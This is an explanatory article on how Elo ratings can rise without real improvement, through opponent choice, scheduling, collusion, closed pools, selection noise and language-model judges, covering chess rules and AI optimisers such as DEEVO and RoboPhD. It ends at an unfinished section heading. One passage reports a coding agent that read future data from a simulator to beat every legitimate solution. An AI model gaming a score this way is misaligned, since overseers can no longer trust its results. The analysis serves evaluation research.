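# How a system can raise its Elo rating without improving: opponent choice, match scheduling, collusion, selection noise and judge exploitation

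## What is an Elo rating, and how is it used to drive optimisation?

An Elo rating is a number that represents a player's strength in a two-sided contest and changes after every match according to the result. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The World Chess Federation followed in 1970, and other sports, board games and video games have since adopted it. AI developers use it to rank language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some also use it to decide which version of a system to keep and build on, so it matters whether a rating can rise without the system improving.

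### From results to a number

The calculation starts from a player's expected score, the share of the points predicted from the two players' ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0.

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

After the match, the player's rating moves in proportion to the difference between the result and that prediction:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

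The K-factor, K, is a constant that sets the maximum number of points a rating can change after a single result. The World Chess Federation uses 10 for its top players, and AI projects often use 32.

Suppose a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1500, with K = 32. The favourite's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 0.64. If the favourite wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), about 11.5 points, and the underdog loses the same amount, which leaves them at 1611.5 and 1488.5. If the underdog wins, it gains about 20.5 points and the favourite loses the same amount.

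The formula can also be inverted to calculate a rating gap from a score. A player who scores a fraction p against an opponent should be rated 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)) points above it, so a win rate of 64% corresponds to a gap of about 100 points.

| Rating gap | Favourite's expected score | Points moved if the favourite wins (K = 32) | Points moved if the underdog wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 | 16 |
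| 100 | 64% | 11.5 | 20.5 |
| 200 | 76% | 7.7 | 24.3 |
| 400 | 91% | 2.9 | 29.1 |

The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to everybody would change no prediction, and a 1600 in one pool (the set of players whose matches determine one another's ratings) has no fixed meaning in another. Each match moves points from the loser to the winner, so the pool's total changes only when players enter or leave. If a player's rating is already right, the gains and losses cancel on average. The favourite above, for example, wins 11.5 points 64% of the time and loses 20.5 points the other 36%.

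### The model underneath

That cancelling depends on the assumption in the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model behind Elo, that each player has one strength and the difference between two strengths fixes the probability that one beats the other. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, describe the Elo update as stochastic gradient descent on this model, a standard fitting method that adjusts the estimates a little after each observation. Because the step size never shrinks, the ratings keep fluctuating around a point slightly off the players' true strengths, though Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that ratings averaged over many matches come close. Their proof requires matches to connect the whole pool. If one group of players never meets the rest, the results can't place the two groups on a common scale.

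A player's rating stops drifting when its actual and expected scores match on average over the opponents it meets. Apart from random fluctuations, the rating settles at the same value whoever those opponents are, provided the Bradley-Terry model holds. When it doesn't, the rating can depend on the mix of opponents.

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the model on eight real datasets and rejected it on all of them. The datasets included chess, Go, tennis, StarCraft and votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two language models. For most of the datasets, they fitted ratings on one part of the games, then tested whether each player's separate rating helped predict the rest after accounting for the difference in strength. If the model were correct, it would not help.

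Elo still predicted well. In the tennis data, with about 52 matches per player, its prediction error (cross-entropy, where a coin toss scores 0.693) was 0.624, against 0.682 for a table of every pair's past win rates. Tang and colleagues put this down to sparse data, since a more flexible system needs many more games before it predicts better. In Hearthstone, with 27 players and thousands of games for each, the flexible systems did predict slightly better. So a wrong model can be useful for forecasting ordinary matches but unreliable for ranking. Tang and colleagues warn that Elo can fail to produce a consistent order under arbitrary matchmaking, even where one exists.

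A single rating per player cannot represent intransitive results, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose rock players beat scissors players 75% of the time, scissors beat paper 75% and paper beat rock 75%. With one of each in the pool, all three get the same rating. If seven more scissors players join and everyone plays everyone equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit puts rock about 130 points above the scissors players and paper about 130 below them, even though rock plays exactly as before. Those ratings predict that rock beats paper 82% of the time, but it actually loses 75% of the time.

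Cycles of this sort occur in trained systems. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) reports a million matches among ten teams of simulated footballers, trained at DeepMind to play two-a-side. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Draws inflate all three figures, so the cycle may be milder than it looks. Elo ratings from the tournament put B first at 1084, C second at 1069 and A fifth at 1016. By the Elo formula, B should beat A about 60% of the time (the paper gives 62%), which makes B the wrong favourite if draws were few.

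### Match by match, or all at once

Chess federations update ratings as results come in, so the order of the results affects the final ratings. If two players rated 1500 each beat the other once, with K = 32, the winner of the first match rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. The loser then gains 17.5 points for beating a slightly higher-rated opponent in the return match, and finishes about three points ahead. If the two matches were swapped, the other player would finish ahead.

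*SciArena* (2025), an evaluation platform for questions about the scientific literature, and *GenAI Arena* (2024), a platform for comparing generative models, note this sensitivity. To address it, *GenAI Arena* follows Chatbot Arena in keeping all the comparisons and finding the Bradley-Terry strengths that make them jointly most likely. People still call the results "Elo" because they use the same 400-point scale. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which evolves debating strategies for language models, also fits ratings to whole tournaments, by minimising the squared error between predicted and observed results.

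Fitting removes the effect of order and nothing else. Rock's 130 points in the example above came from a fit.

### Why optimise against a rating?

Many methods for improving a system make a batch of candidates (prompts, programs, agents or model versions), keep the good ones, vary them and repeat. This requires a fitness function, a score used to decide which candidates to keep. For many tasks, nobody has one. There is no answer key for a short story, and no fixed standard for football skill in a new simulated world where every player is still learning. It is often much easier to judge which of two attempts is better. Elo turns many such judgements into one number per candidate, without requiring every candidate to meet every other.

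In an early and explicit case, Liu and colleagues used Elo ratings to guide population-based training, in which many agents learn side by side and altered copies of the stronger agents periodically replace the weaker ones. For each training match, the system drew four agents uniformly at random from a population of 32, split them into two teams, and updated the ratings with a K of only 0.1 because single results were so noisy. After an agent had learned from two billion frames of play, and then at intervals of at least 400 million, the system compared it with another agent chosen at random from those eligible. If the ratings gave the first agent an expected score below 0.47, a gap of about 21 points, it copied the other's network weights. It also had an even chance of copying each of the other's settings, such as the learning rate, and some of its settings then mutated.

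They used Elo because they cared about winning. They also gave agents small rewards for running towards the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal. These rewards made early learning easier but would have distorted the objective if left at full strength. Selection on match results tuned their weights, and the weight on running towards the ball soon fell.

However, the kind of agent that ranked first by Elo in a tournament among Liu and colleagues' own trained teams ranked below another kind when both played three outside evaluation teams. Liu and colleagues read this as a sign that the training population was less diverse than the evaluation set.

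### DEEVO: evolving prompts by debate

A more recent system, DEEVO, applies the idea to prompts, the written instructions that steer a language model. Nair, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) built it at Amazon to improve prompts for tasks with no ground truth to score against, and describe it in *Tournament of Prompts*.

1. The program starts with ten prompts, each rated 1000, and pairs them at random.
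2. For each pair it picks one task input, and a language model answers it twice, once under each prompt.
3. Two language-model debaters argue over the answers for three rounds, one defending each. A final model call names the winner, so the judge (whatever decides a match) is itself a language model.
4. The winning prompt takes points from the losing one by the usual formula.
5. A language model reads the debate and writes a child prompt that combines the strengths of both parents. With probability 0.4, a further call edits the child. The child enters the pool at 1000.
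6. The program chooses the next generation. A quota of places goes to the top-rated newcomers, and the highest-rated prompts of any age fill the rest.
7. After five generations it returns the prompt with the highest rating.

The quota exists because Elo puts newcomers at a disadvantage: they need many matches to earn an accurate rating, while veterans' ratings become slow to change. But the program creates children and selects among them in the same generation, with no match in between. Every child therefore still has a rating of exactly 1000 at selection, so the "top-rated newcomer" criterion can't distinguish between them. An untested child also outranks any parent whose rating has fallen below 1000.

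With K = 32 for illustration, five prompts win in the first generation and rise to 1016, five lose and drop to 984, and five children enter at 1000. The ten highest are the winners and the children, so every prompt that lost its one match is removed. (The paper's pseudocode reserves the non-quota places for veterans, in which case some losers could survive.) The survivors average 1008. Deciding the matches by coin toss would also raise the average to 1008, and would raise it again in the next generation. Matches only transfer points between prompts, so the average rises because the prompts that lost points are removed.

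Nair and colleagues present a rising average Elo over five generations as a sign that the prompts are improving. If the average covers the survivors, some rise is expected whether or not the prompts improve. The rating of the prompt that DEEVO returns is also weak evidence, because no prompt can have played more than five matches.

Tests outside the ratings provide better evidence. On a labelled test of customer-service dialogues, DEEVO's prompts reached 83.7% accuracy, against 68.5% for the bare model and 77.3% for the strongest rival method. On a navigation puzzle they tied with that rival. So the process did find good prompts, and the judge's verdicts must have carried some information, because accuracy on the dialogues fell to 74.1% when a single model call replaced the debate. But Elo correlated only weakly with accuracy. The correlations were 0.137 and 0.156, which are statistically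 significant but account for only about 2% of the variation. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of Elo as a reliable proxy for a ground-truth score. The paper's limitations section is more cautious, and warns that the debating models may develop their own criteria, which drift away from what users want.

### Later users

*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) evolves whole programs, such as agents that solve visual puzzles or write database queries. In each round, three agents attempt the same 20 freshly drawn examples, and the more accurate agent in each pair wins. Ratings start at 1500 and are updated with K = 32. The round's winner then competes against a newly written agent and a third drawn at random from the two highest-rated others. At the end, *RoboPhD* returns the agent with the highest Elo. The task's own scoring decides who wins, so there is no language-model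 judge to exploit.

Liu and colleagues used Elo as an active selection mechanism for evolution seven years before Borthwick and colleagues claimed to introduce it, and DEEVO did so one year before. It is also unclear how much the rating contributes. Borthwick and colleagues tested a plain king-of-the-hill version, in which a champion meets one challenger per round, and it beat the Elo version on two of four benchmarks and lost on the other two. They acknowledge the effect of noise, calculating that among three agents with true accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68%, the best one comes first in only 45% of rounds.

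*PrefPO* (2026), a prompt optimiser, similarly showed no noticeable gain from always comparing its two top-rated variants instead of drawing variants at random. *AutoSG* (2026) relies much more on the rating. It generates solvers for expensive optimisation problems and picks the final one purely by Elo, from matches that a language model judges without running any test instances.

### Opponents, results and the judge

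All of these ratings depend on which opponents a candidate played, which results were counted and which judge picked the winners. The systems above set these inputs very differently. DEEVO pairs prompts at random, while *AutoSG*, after an opening phase, favours pairs with close ratings and candidates with few matches. DEEVO decides whether a prompt survives each generation on a single verdict, while RoboPhD uses 20 examples per round. An optimiser that can influence any of these inputs can raise a candidate's rating without improving the candidate.

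Optimisation can favour inflated ratings without any plan to do so. Among a hundred prompts of identical quality, some will have drawn weak opponents, some will have been lucky in their few matches, and some will happen to produce answers in a style that the judge prefers. Their ratings will differ although their strengths do not, and the selection step will keep the highest-rated prompts. Because selection is based only on the total rating, it cannot separate points earned by skill from points earned in other ways.

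Some of these advantages last longer than others. When a child prompt starts at 1000, it does not inherit the points its parent gained from weak opponents or lucky verdicts. It does inherit any style the judge likes, because that style is part of the text, so this advantage can help the child win again and can build up over many generations.

People and capable agents can deliberately target the same inputs, though it is not always obvious whether they did so on purpose. While developing their benchmarks, Borthwick and colleagues ran a rival method that keeps or discards one program at a time, without using Elo. On a cloud-scheduling task, its coding agent found that it could read the future availability of cheap machines from the simulator, and so beat every legitimate solution. It is debatable whether the agent meant to cheat, but the method would have kept the program either way, because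 its decisions were based only on the score.

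## Can a player raise its rating by choosing its opponents?

In the optimisers described so far, a program pairs the candidates and no candidate can turn down a match. Chess professionals, by contrast, pick which tournaments to enter, and some online games show each challenger's rating before a player accepts, or let players leave without penalty after seeing their opponent. Most of the evidence on choosing opponents therefore comes from chess and video games, but the arithmetic applies to anything with an Elo rating.

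### What one match is worth

Take a player whose current rating may be wrong, and an opponent whose rating is right. The player's true strength fixes the probability p that it wins. Its current rating gives the predicted probability q. A win earns K × (1 − q) points and a loss costs K × q, so on average

expected gain = p × K × (1 − q) − (1 − p) × K × q = K × (p − q)

Bodwin and Zhang (2022) prove the same identity for a broad class of rating systems in *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*. If the player's rating is correct, p equals q and the expected gain is zero against every opponent. If the player is underrated, p always exceeds q, by an amount that depends on the opponent. The Elo curve is steepest where two players are equal and flattens as the gap grows, so the difference between p and q is largest when the opponent is exactly halfway between the player's current rating and its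 true strength.

For a player with a current rating of 1500, a true strength of 1700 and K = 32, the formula gives:

| Opponent's rating | True win probability | Predicted win probability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 98.3% | 94.7% | 1.1 |
| 1500 | 76.0% | 50.0% | 8.3 |
| 1600 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 9.0 |
| 1700 | 50.0% | 24.0% | 8.3 |
| 2000 | 15.1% | 5.3% | 3.1 |

Beating opponents rated 2000 would earn about 30 points per win, but the player wins too rarely for them to be the best choice. At the start, the player's rating climbs nearly three times as fast against opponents rated 1600.

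Once the rating reaches the player's true strength of 1700, the expected gain against any opponent is zero, and above 1700 it is negative. Under the model's own assumptions, preferring certain opponents therefore gets the rating to true strength faster but doesn't raise its average above that level, apart from the small offset that a constant K leaves anyway.

This depends on four conditions, each of which can fail. The player must not choose opponents based on its own ups and downs, its strength must be the same against everyone, the rating system must apply the predicted score in full, and the opponents must be correctly rated.

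The simplest way is to play overrated opponents. A correctly rated 1500 player who meets an opponent rated 1500 but with a true strength of 1400 wins 64% of the time and gains 4.5 points per game on average. Langholf (2018), in *The self-justifying Elo rating system*, notes that this tempts players to avoid underrated opponents and seek out overrated ones. His remedy is to recompute all ratings from all results, using expected scores based on the final ratings. A win over an overrated opponent then loses value as later results bring that opponent's rating down. Under ordinary Elo, the winner keeps the points until it loses them in later matches. To stay ahead, it needs a steady supply of overrated opponents, such as newcomers who enter the pool with too high a rating.

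### Good days and bad days

For an overrated player, the expected gains in the table above become expected losses. They are largest against the halfway opponent and smallest against an opponent who is far stronger or far weaker. A player that can tell when it is underrated and when it is overrated can choose opponents to get large expected gains when underrated and small expected losses when overrated.

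Suppose a player's strength is 1700 on good days and 1500 on bad days, and it plays equally often on both. If it always plays opponents rated 1600, its rating settles around 1600. If it instead plays opponents rated 1675 on good days and 2000 on bad days, its rating settles at about 1654, although its average strength is still 1600. At that rating, with K = 32, it gains an average of 2.1 points per match on good days and loses 2.1 on bad ones. Not playing at all on bad days would raise its rating further, to 1700.

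How much this matters depends on how much a player's strength varies. Bodwin and Zhang cite an estimate by chess experts that it moves by about 200 points either way from day to day, but they found no statistical validation of that estimate. The trick doesn't strictly require strength to vary. A program with frozen weights has the same strength every day, but its rating still drifts up and down with luck, and its owner could choose opponents, or stop playing, based on its current rating.

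### An opponent with a weakness

A player may also raise its rating by repeatedly playing an opponent it beats far more often than the ratings predict. The opponent might be a chess program that always mishandles one opening, or a debating prompt that is weak against one kind of argument. If the player beats this opponent 90% of the time and plays nobody else, its rating settles 400 × log10(0.9 / 0.1), or about 382 points, above the opponent's. If the opponent's rating stays fixed at 1500, the player ends up at about 1882. The player would keep that rating even if it would lose to every other player rated 1500, because it never plays them.

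Playing other opponents as well reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If half of the player's matches are against the weak spot and half are against ordinary opponents rated 1500, whom it beats 50% of the time, it scores 70% overall and its rating settles near 1647.

The expected-gain formula doesn't rule this out, because this player, like rock in the earlier example, has no single true strength. No one has to look for the weakness, because selecting candidates by rating tends to keep those whose habits happen to exploit it.

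### FIDE's 400-point rule

The World Chess Federation, FIDE, has for years limited how large a rating difference can count. Under its 400-point rule, any bigger difference counted as 400. By the Elo formula, a favourite who is really 800 points stronger should score 0.990 per game, but the capped prediction is only 0.909. With K = 10, the favourite therefore gains an average of 0.8 rating points per game.

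Normally, as a player's rating rises, its predicted score rises too, until the gains stop. With the cap, the favourite's predicted score stays at 0.909 however high its rating climbs, so a hundred such games add about 80 points and the next hundred add another 80.

Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, drew public attention to the rule in September 2025. *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) reports that he won all 11 of his games in the Louisiana and Iowa state championships, against opponents rated no higher than 2250, and gained nine points. FIDE's table of expected scores differs slightly from the formula and puts the capped prediction at 92%, so each win was worth 0.8 points. He played to reach the 40 rated games he needed to qualify by rating for the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, rather than to gain points, and weak local events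 were a quick way to collect games.

FIDE responded within weeks with a rule change that took effect on 1 October 2025. It now uses the full rating difference for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 people, and keeps the cap for everybody else. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, described the aim as "No more farming". *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports that he also said at least five other players above 2650 had regularly entered events full of very low-rated opponents in 2024 and 2025.

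Whether the change makes ratings more accurate depends on what strong players actually score in these games. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) gives figures from Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician who has advised FIDE. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated from 2600 to 2799 played 199 games against opponents rated below 2000 and scored 192 points, or 96.5%. That is well above the capped 92%, so under the old rule these players gained rating points on average. But FIDE's full table predicts 100% for a gap of about 750 points, which is too high.

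Sonas illustrates this with a grandmaster who scores a typical 12.5 out of 13 in two such tournaments. He also suggests a cap at 500 or 600 points as a possible compromise. His expected scores give these results at K = 10:

| Largest difference that counts | Predicted score per game | Rating change after 12.5 out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 92% | +5.4 |
| 500 points | 96% | +0.2 |
| 600 points | 98% | −2.4 |
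| No limit | 100% | −5.0 |

On these numbers, a 500-point cap would have come closest to neutral. FIDE's rule replaces a reward for playing weak opponents with a penalty of about the same size. It also creates a jump at 2650, where a player just below the threshold should expect to gain about five points from the two tournaments and a player just above it should expect to lose about five.

TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* that several players objected on similar grounds. Bartlomiej Macieja, a former Polish champion, argued that the Elo formula underestimates the weaker player's chances when the gap is very large, so top players will now lose rating by entering open tournaments. Sonas's data support him. Macieja also complained that this was the fourth wording of the rule in four years and that FIDE had published no analysis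 of its effects. Sutovsky acknowledged that nobody had run simulations, but said they weren't needed. Levy Rozman, an international master and YouTuber, pointed out that players need rating points to get invited to elite tournaments. David Howell, an English grandmaster, proposed leaving the formula alone and requiring anybody who wants to qualify for the Candidates by rating to play opponents whose average rating is above a set minimum.

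An earlier wording, in force from January 2022 to February 2024, let a player benefit from the cap only once per tournament. It would have given Nakamura almost no rating points for most of his 11 wins, without affecting the occasional mismatch in an open event.

A similar dispute arose in rapid and blitz chess, where a rule introduced by FIDE (2024) leaves a game unrated if the players are 600 or more points apart and one of them is above 2600. FIDE's software failed to apply the rule for most of a year. When FIDE corrected the ratings in September 2025, Oleksandr Bortnyk, one of the world's highest-rated blitz players, accused it of stealing his points. Sutovsky replied that most of Bortnyk's gains in recent years came from hundreds of games against players nearly 1000 points below him. Bortnyk said that he doesn't farm and simply plays the blitz tournaments available where he lives. Both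 can be right, because he gained the same points under the formula whatever his reasons for entering.

The new rule soon affected Nakamura. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that he won a small Canadian event with 5.5 out of 6 and lost 3.4 rating points. He still got into the 2026 Candidates through the rating place, according to Hindustan Times' *Fide does away with rating spot for Candidates 2028*. In 2026 FIDE removed that place from the next cycle, which takes away one of the largest rewards for a high rating. FIDE said it wanted to put more emphasis on results achieved during the cycle, and didn't mention weak events in its announcement.

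### Could a different formula make players indifferent?

Bodwin and Zhang ask whether a rating system could remove the incentive to choose opponents. They study systems that keep one number per player and update it after each match, using only that match's result and the two players' current ratings, by moving points from the loser to the winner. Each system has a skill curve, which gives the win probability for any two true ratings, and a K-function, which sets how many points are at stake for any two current ratings. In plain Elo the K-function is a constant.

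They call a system *opponent indifferent* if a player's expected gain against a correctly rated opponent depends only on the player's own current and true ratings. An underrated player would then expect the same gain from any correctly rated opponent, and an overrated player the same loss, so a player could not benefit from choosing different opponents on good and bad days.

Elo fails this test. Putting more points at stake in lopsided matches, where the expected gains are small, would not fix it, because Bodwin and Zhang prove that K has to be constant in any indifferent system, unless every match is a coin toss. With K constant, p − q must be the same against every opponent, which is only possible if advantages add up. If B beats A 75% of the time, B has an advantage of 25 percentage points over an even match. If C has the same advantage over B, then C's advantage over A must be 50 points,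 which means C always wins. (Elo would give C 90%.) No player D could then beat C 75% of the time, because D would have to beat A 125% of the time.

In an opponent-indifferent system, a ladder on which each player beats the one below with probability p or more can have at most 2p / (2p − 1) players. The limit is three players when p is 75%, and six when p is 60%. Real games have longer ladders. Bodwin and Zhang's informal chess example runs from beginner to hobbyist to expert to master, each winning 95% of the time against the one before, but at 95% the limit is two players. Their impossibility theorem is the general result that no opponent-indifferent system has *full scale*, meaning an endless ladder of ratings in which each beats the one below with at least some fixed probability above one half.

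Bodwin and Zhang therefore propose a weaker condition, *P opponent indifference*, which requires the expected gain to be the same only for opponents who are reasonably well matched with the player. The skill curve must put such an opponent's chances within P of 50%, both against the player's current rating and against its true strength. Advantages then have to add up only over short stretches of the rating scale, so the scale can be unbounded. Bodwin and Zhang prove that a system has this property exactly when K is constant within the range and the win probability there equals 0.5 plus the difference between two values, one for each player's rating.

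A stricter version also requires that a player have no reason to prefer one opponent over another if both are misrated by the same amount. Only a skill curve that is a straight line, at least within the range, meets this requirement. Sonas had proposed such a system in 2002 for a different reason. He had found that in games between highly rated chess players, a straight line, cut off at a gap of 400 points, fitted the results as well as Elo's curve did.

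With a straight line the opponent's rating drops out of the calculation:

expected gain = K × slope × (true strength − current rating)

Suppose the stronger player's expected score rose in a straight line from 50% for equal players to 92% at a gap of 400 points. The player from the first table, rated 1500 with a true strength of 1700, would then expect to gain 6.7 rating points from a game against any opponent rated from 1300 to 1900. Under Elo, the expected gain depends on which opponent it picks.

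This works well, but only for a narrow problem. The line goes flat beyond 400 points, just as FIDE's cap did, and players there are no longer indifferent between opponents. All of Nakamura's September opponents were outside that range. Overrated opponents also remain attractive. On the same line, an opponent who is overrated by 100 points is worth an extra 3.4 points per match, and the stricter property only makes that bonus the same at every level. The theorems all assume that the skill curve is right and that each player has a single true strength, so they don't cover a player who has found an opponent's weak spot. The straight line also has limits as a description of chess, since Elo's curve looked better when Sonas examined all FIDE-rated games in 2011, including those of weaker players.

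### Losing on purpose

Glicko-2, a widely used successor to Elo, lets a player change how much its future matches count, which is impossible in plain Elo with a constant K. It tracks each player's volatility, an estimate of how erratic their results are, and makes bigger rating changes when volatility is high. This helps ratings catch up when a player suddenly improves.

However, a player can be erratic deliberately. Bodwin and Zhang describe *volatility hacking*, in which a player first loses many matches in a row to reach a level where it can win or lose at will. It then alternates wins and losses, which raises its volatility while keeping its rating roughly steady. Finally it plays to win, and its high volatility enlarges its gains, taking it well past its original rating. Pokémon Go players used this method on the game's leaderboard. Ebtekar and Liu (2021) say in *An Elo-like System for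 Massive Multiplayer Competitions* that players found the same kind of exploit at TopCoder, a programming contest site whose rating system also tracks volatility.

This is hard to do by accident, unlike entering a weak tournament. But an erratic candidate in an optimiser might benefit from volatility without any deliberate strategy, because larger rating swings make it more likely to be at the top of the table when the optimiser selects.

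Ebtekar and Liu designed Elo-MMR, a rating system for contests with many participants, so that a player never benefits from losing on purpose. After each contest, the system estimates each player's performance, which is roughly the level at which a player would be expected to finish where this one did. It then sets the player's rating to a kind of weighted average of their past performances, in which unusual ones count for less. Performances also lose weight as they age, at a rate that doesn't depend on how good they were.

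The main theorem that follows from this structure is that a player can never end up with a higher rating because it did worse. A better finish in any past contest always raises that contest's performance estimate, and a higher estimate always raises the current rating. Elo-MMR still changes inconsistent players' ratings more after a new result, because scattered past performances hold the rating in place less firmly than a tight cluster does. But a deliberate failure stays in the average as a low performance, and the larger rating changes can't outweigh its effect.

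Elo-MMR resists manipulation with little loss of accuracy. On data from Codeforces, another programming site, its ratings predicted 78.6% of pairwise results correctly, against 78.3% for the site's own system. On TopCoder's data, the figures were 73.1% and 72.3%.

The theorem covers a player's effort, though, not its choice of contests. It compares the player's better and worse finishes while holding fixed which contests everyone entered and how the other players did against one another. It therefore doesn't apply to a player who enters only on good days, who could still end up with a higher rating.

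## Can players raise a rating by colluding or by keeping the pool closed?

A player who picks opponents shrewdly takes points from people who are trying to win. It is easier to take points from friends who agree to lose, or from newcomers whose starting ratings are too high. Elo matches only move points between players. If a pool's ratings were accurate to begin with, one player can be overrated by 300 points only if the others are underrated by a total of 300, or if someone brought in extra points from outside.

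### Newcomers who bring points

Suppose every newcomer enters a pool at 1000 but has a true strength of 800, plays one match against the same veteran and leaves. The veteran's predicted score depends on the gap between its rating and 1000, and its actual score on the gap between its true strength and 800. The two match, and the rating settles, where

veteran's rating − 1000 = veteran's true strength − 800

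which is 200 points above the veteran's true strength, however strong it is. A veteran with a true strength of 1000 at first scores 76% where the ratings predict 50%. With K = 32, it gains an average of 8.3 points from the first newcomer and needs about 35 newcomers to reach 1150. The climb then slows and stops near 1200.

Nobody in this example cheats. If the newcomers stayed and everyone played everyone, the gaps between players' ratings would become correct, with the veteran 200 points above the rest, but every rating would still be about 200 points too high compared with a correctly rated pool elsewhere. Nobody could detect this from results inside the pool, because Elo's predictions use only the gaps.

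An evolutionary loop such as DEEVO, which adds offspring at a default rating, can have the same effect without any collusion. If most offspring are weaker than that rating implies, each loses a few points to an older candidate before the loop deletes it. The survivors' ratings rise even though they haven't improved. A candidate that has lasted ten generations also tends to be rated above an equally strong newcomer, because it has collected points from ten batches of weak offspring.

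Chess federations often have the opposite problem, because children join with low ratings, improve faster than their ratings rise, and take points from adults whose strength hasn't changed. To offset this, the United States Chess Federation (US Chess) adds points to the pool. Its proposal for a revised system would give bonus points to players who do much better than predicted over an event, provided the event has at least four rounds and the player doesn't meet anyone twice. Whatever their purpose, these conditions would stop two friends from earning bonuses in a private match.

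US Chess (2024) tracks the general level of its ratings through established players aged 35 to 45, and its target is the level of late 1997. It has made bonuses easier to earn twice since 2023, but ratings were still below the target, according to a 2026 US Chess report.

### Points from nowhere

A rating floor, which is a level below which a player's rating cannot fall, also adds points to the pool. Before August 1996, a USCF member whose best rating was 1705 had a floor of 1600. If that member fell to 1600 and lost again, the winner gained points and the loser lost none.

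Some players exploited rating floors. USCF's *Proceedings of the 0296 Policy Board Meeting* (1996) describe a growing number of matches and private round robins that included players at their floors, who supplied points to particular people. As a stopgap, the board ruled that nobody could gain points from a player at the floor in a match or round robin. Six months later, the federation's delegates dropped that rule and lowered the floors by 100 points.

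US Chess says its ratings deflated from the mid-1990s to 2000 because it had lowered the rating floors without adding another source of points. Colluders had abused the floors, but the floors had also been offsetting the points lost to improving juniors.

### How far can arranged results take a rating?

When partners lose on purpose, the number of games is the main limit on how high a player's rating can climb. In *Becoming the World's Highest Rated Chess Player*, Shah (2022) asks how high one player can climb if a group of players all start with the same rating and can fix the results of k games.

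Suppose there are only two players and one always wins. Every win pushes the winner up and the loser down, so each further win earns less. The winner's rating never stops rising, but Shah proves that it grows only in proportion to the logarithm of k. On the usual Elo scale, ten times as many games add about 200 points:

| Arranged wins over one partner (K = 32) | Points gained in total |
|---|---|
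| 10 | 110 |
| 100 | 308 |
| 1,000 | 512 |
| 10,000 | 713 |

A larger group can raise one player's rating much further by arranging its wins in a chain. The first player beats the second until the rating gap between them reaches a chosen size. The second then regains points by beating the third, the third by beating the fourth, and so on. This way, nobody has to play a much lower-rated opponent, where a win would earn few points. The leader's gain grows with the cube root of the number of games, k, so eight times as many games double it.

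The cube root comes from the number of games needed to build the line. Putting the leader R points above the starting rating, with a fixed gap between neighbours, takes a number of players proportional to R. Many of them must rise by amounts that are also proportional to R, and those points must pass through a number of players proportional to R. Each game moves only a few points by one place, so the number of games grows as R³.

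Shah's best spacing between neighbours is about 385 Elo points. With K = 32, ten players can then raise their leader's rating by about 1,730 points in at most about 10,000 games, while a single partner would raise it by only 713. The last player ends up about 1,730 points below the starting rating.

Shah also proves that no scheme can beat the cube root by more than a logarithmic factor, even with an unlimited number of players. Rigging matches so that the lower-rated player wins doesn't get around this limit. But the proof assumes that everyone starts at the same rating, so it doesn't cover a pool where a newcomer's first rating depends on who they play.

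### Claude Bloodgood's prison ratings

The best-known example of a closed pool involves Claude Bloodgood, who organised chess in a Virginia prison while serving a life sentence. The Mail & Guardian reports that the USCF ranked him second in the United States in 1996. His rating that year was 2702 by one account and 2712 according to Grinberg in *Killer Bloodgood*, a chess newsletter. Grinberg also lists his earlier ratings, including 1873 in 1978 and 2573 in 1995.

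According to Grinberg, Bloodgood played 3,174 rated games in 699 prison tournaments in about five years from early 1994. Some of these tournaments admitted outsiders, and Virginia players who had faced him told Grinberg that he played more like a 1700 than a 2700. This is second-hand opinion, but the difference is large, since a player of true strength 1700 should score only about 0.3% against a 2700. These games can't account for his whole rating, because Grinberg's list already has him at 2386 in 1993, although the federation's records show no games for him between 1977 and then.

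Bloodgood's accusers said he got prisoners to lose on purpose to a new inmate, to inflate the newcomer's rating, and then beat the newcomer himself. This would be a short version of Shah's line. Bloodgood denied it and said he entered the only tournaments open to him and won because he was the strongest player in the prison. As his rating rose, he reportedly wrote to the federation warning that closed pools inflate ratings. He had taught many of his opponents to play and arranged their federation memberships, which is consistent with both accounts. He had also been the rating statistician for Virginia's chess federation, so he probably understood how the inflation worked.

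A rating alone cannot show whether anyone meant to inflate it, because it can be inflated even when everyone is trying to win. If newcomers all started at one fixed rating, they would need to be overrated by 1000 points to carry a 1700 player to 2700. But suppose a beginner who loses his first games gets a rating 400 points below the veteran who beat him. His expected score against the veteran is then 9%, when his real chances are close to zero. With K = 32, the veteran gains 2.9 points from the next win. Because the veteran's rating has risen, the next beginner starts higher too, so the gains have no natural stopping point, as with FIDE's 400-point cap.

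The USCF's rules at the time seem to have allowed something similar. Lieberman (1996), in *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings*, reports the board's decision that August to stop a newcomer's provisional rating from rising because of a loss.

The federation's other changes also avoided the question of intent. For the same August meetings, USCF (1996) published a proposal from its Ratings Committee to keep prison members off its Top 50 lists. The delegates agreed and, Lieberman reports, also barred the use of prison ratings for invitations. Bloodgood's rating would otherwise have qualified him for the US Championship. The board also allowed the executive director to revise any player's rating on the committee's recommendation.

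The committee also proposed treating a prison member's rating as if it were based on a single game once he became a regular member. His results against outsiders would then have quickly outweighed his results in prison. This would have dealt with the underlying problem, which is that ratings in a closed pool are on their own scale.

### Could learning players collude?

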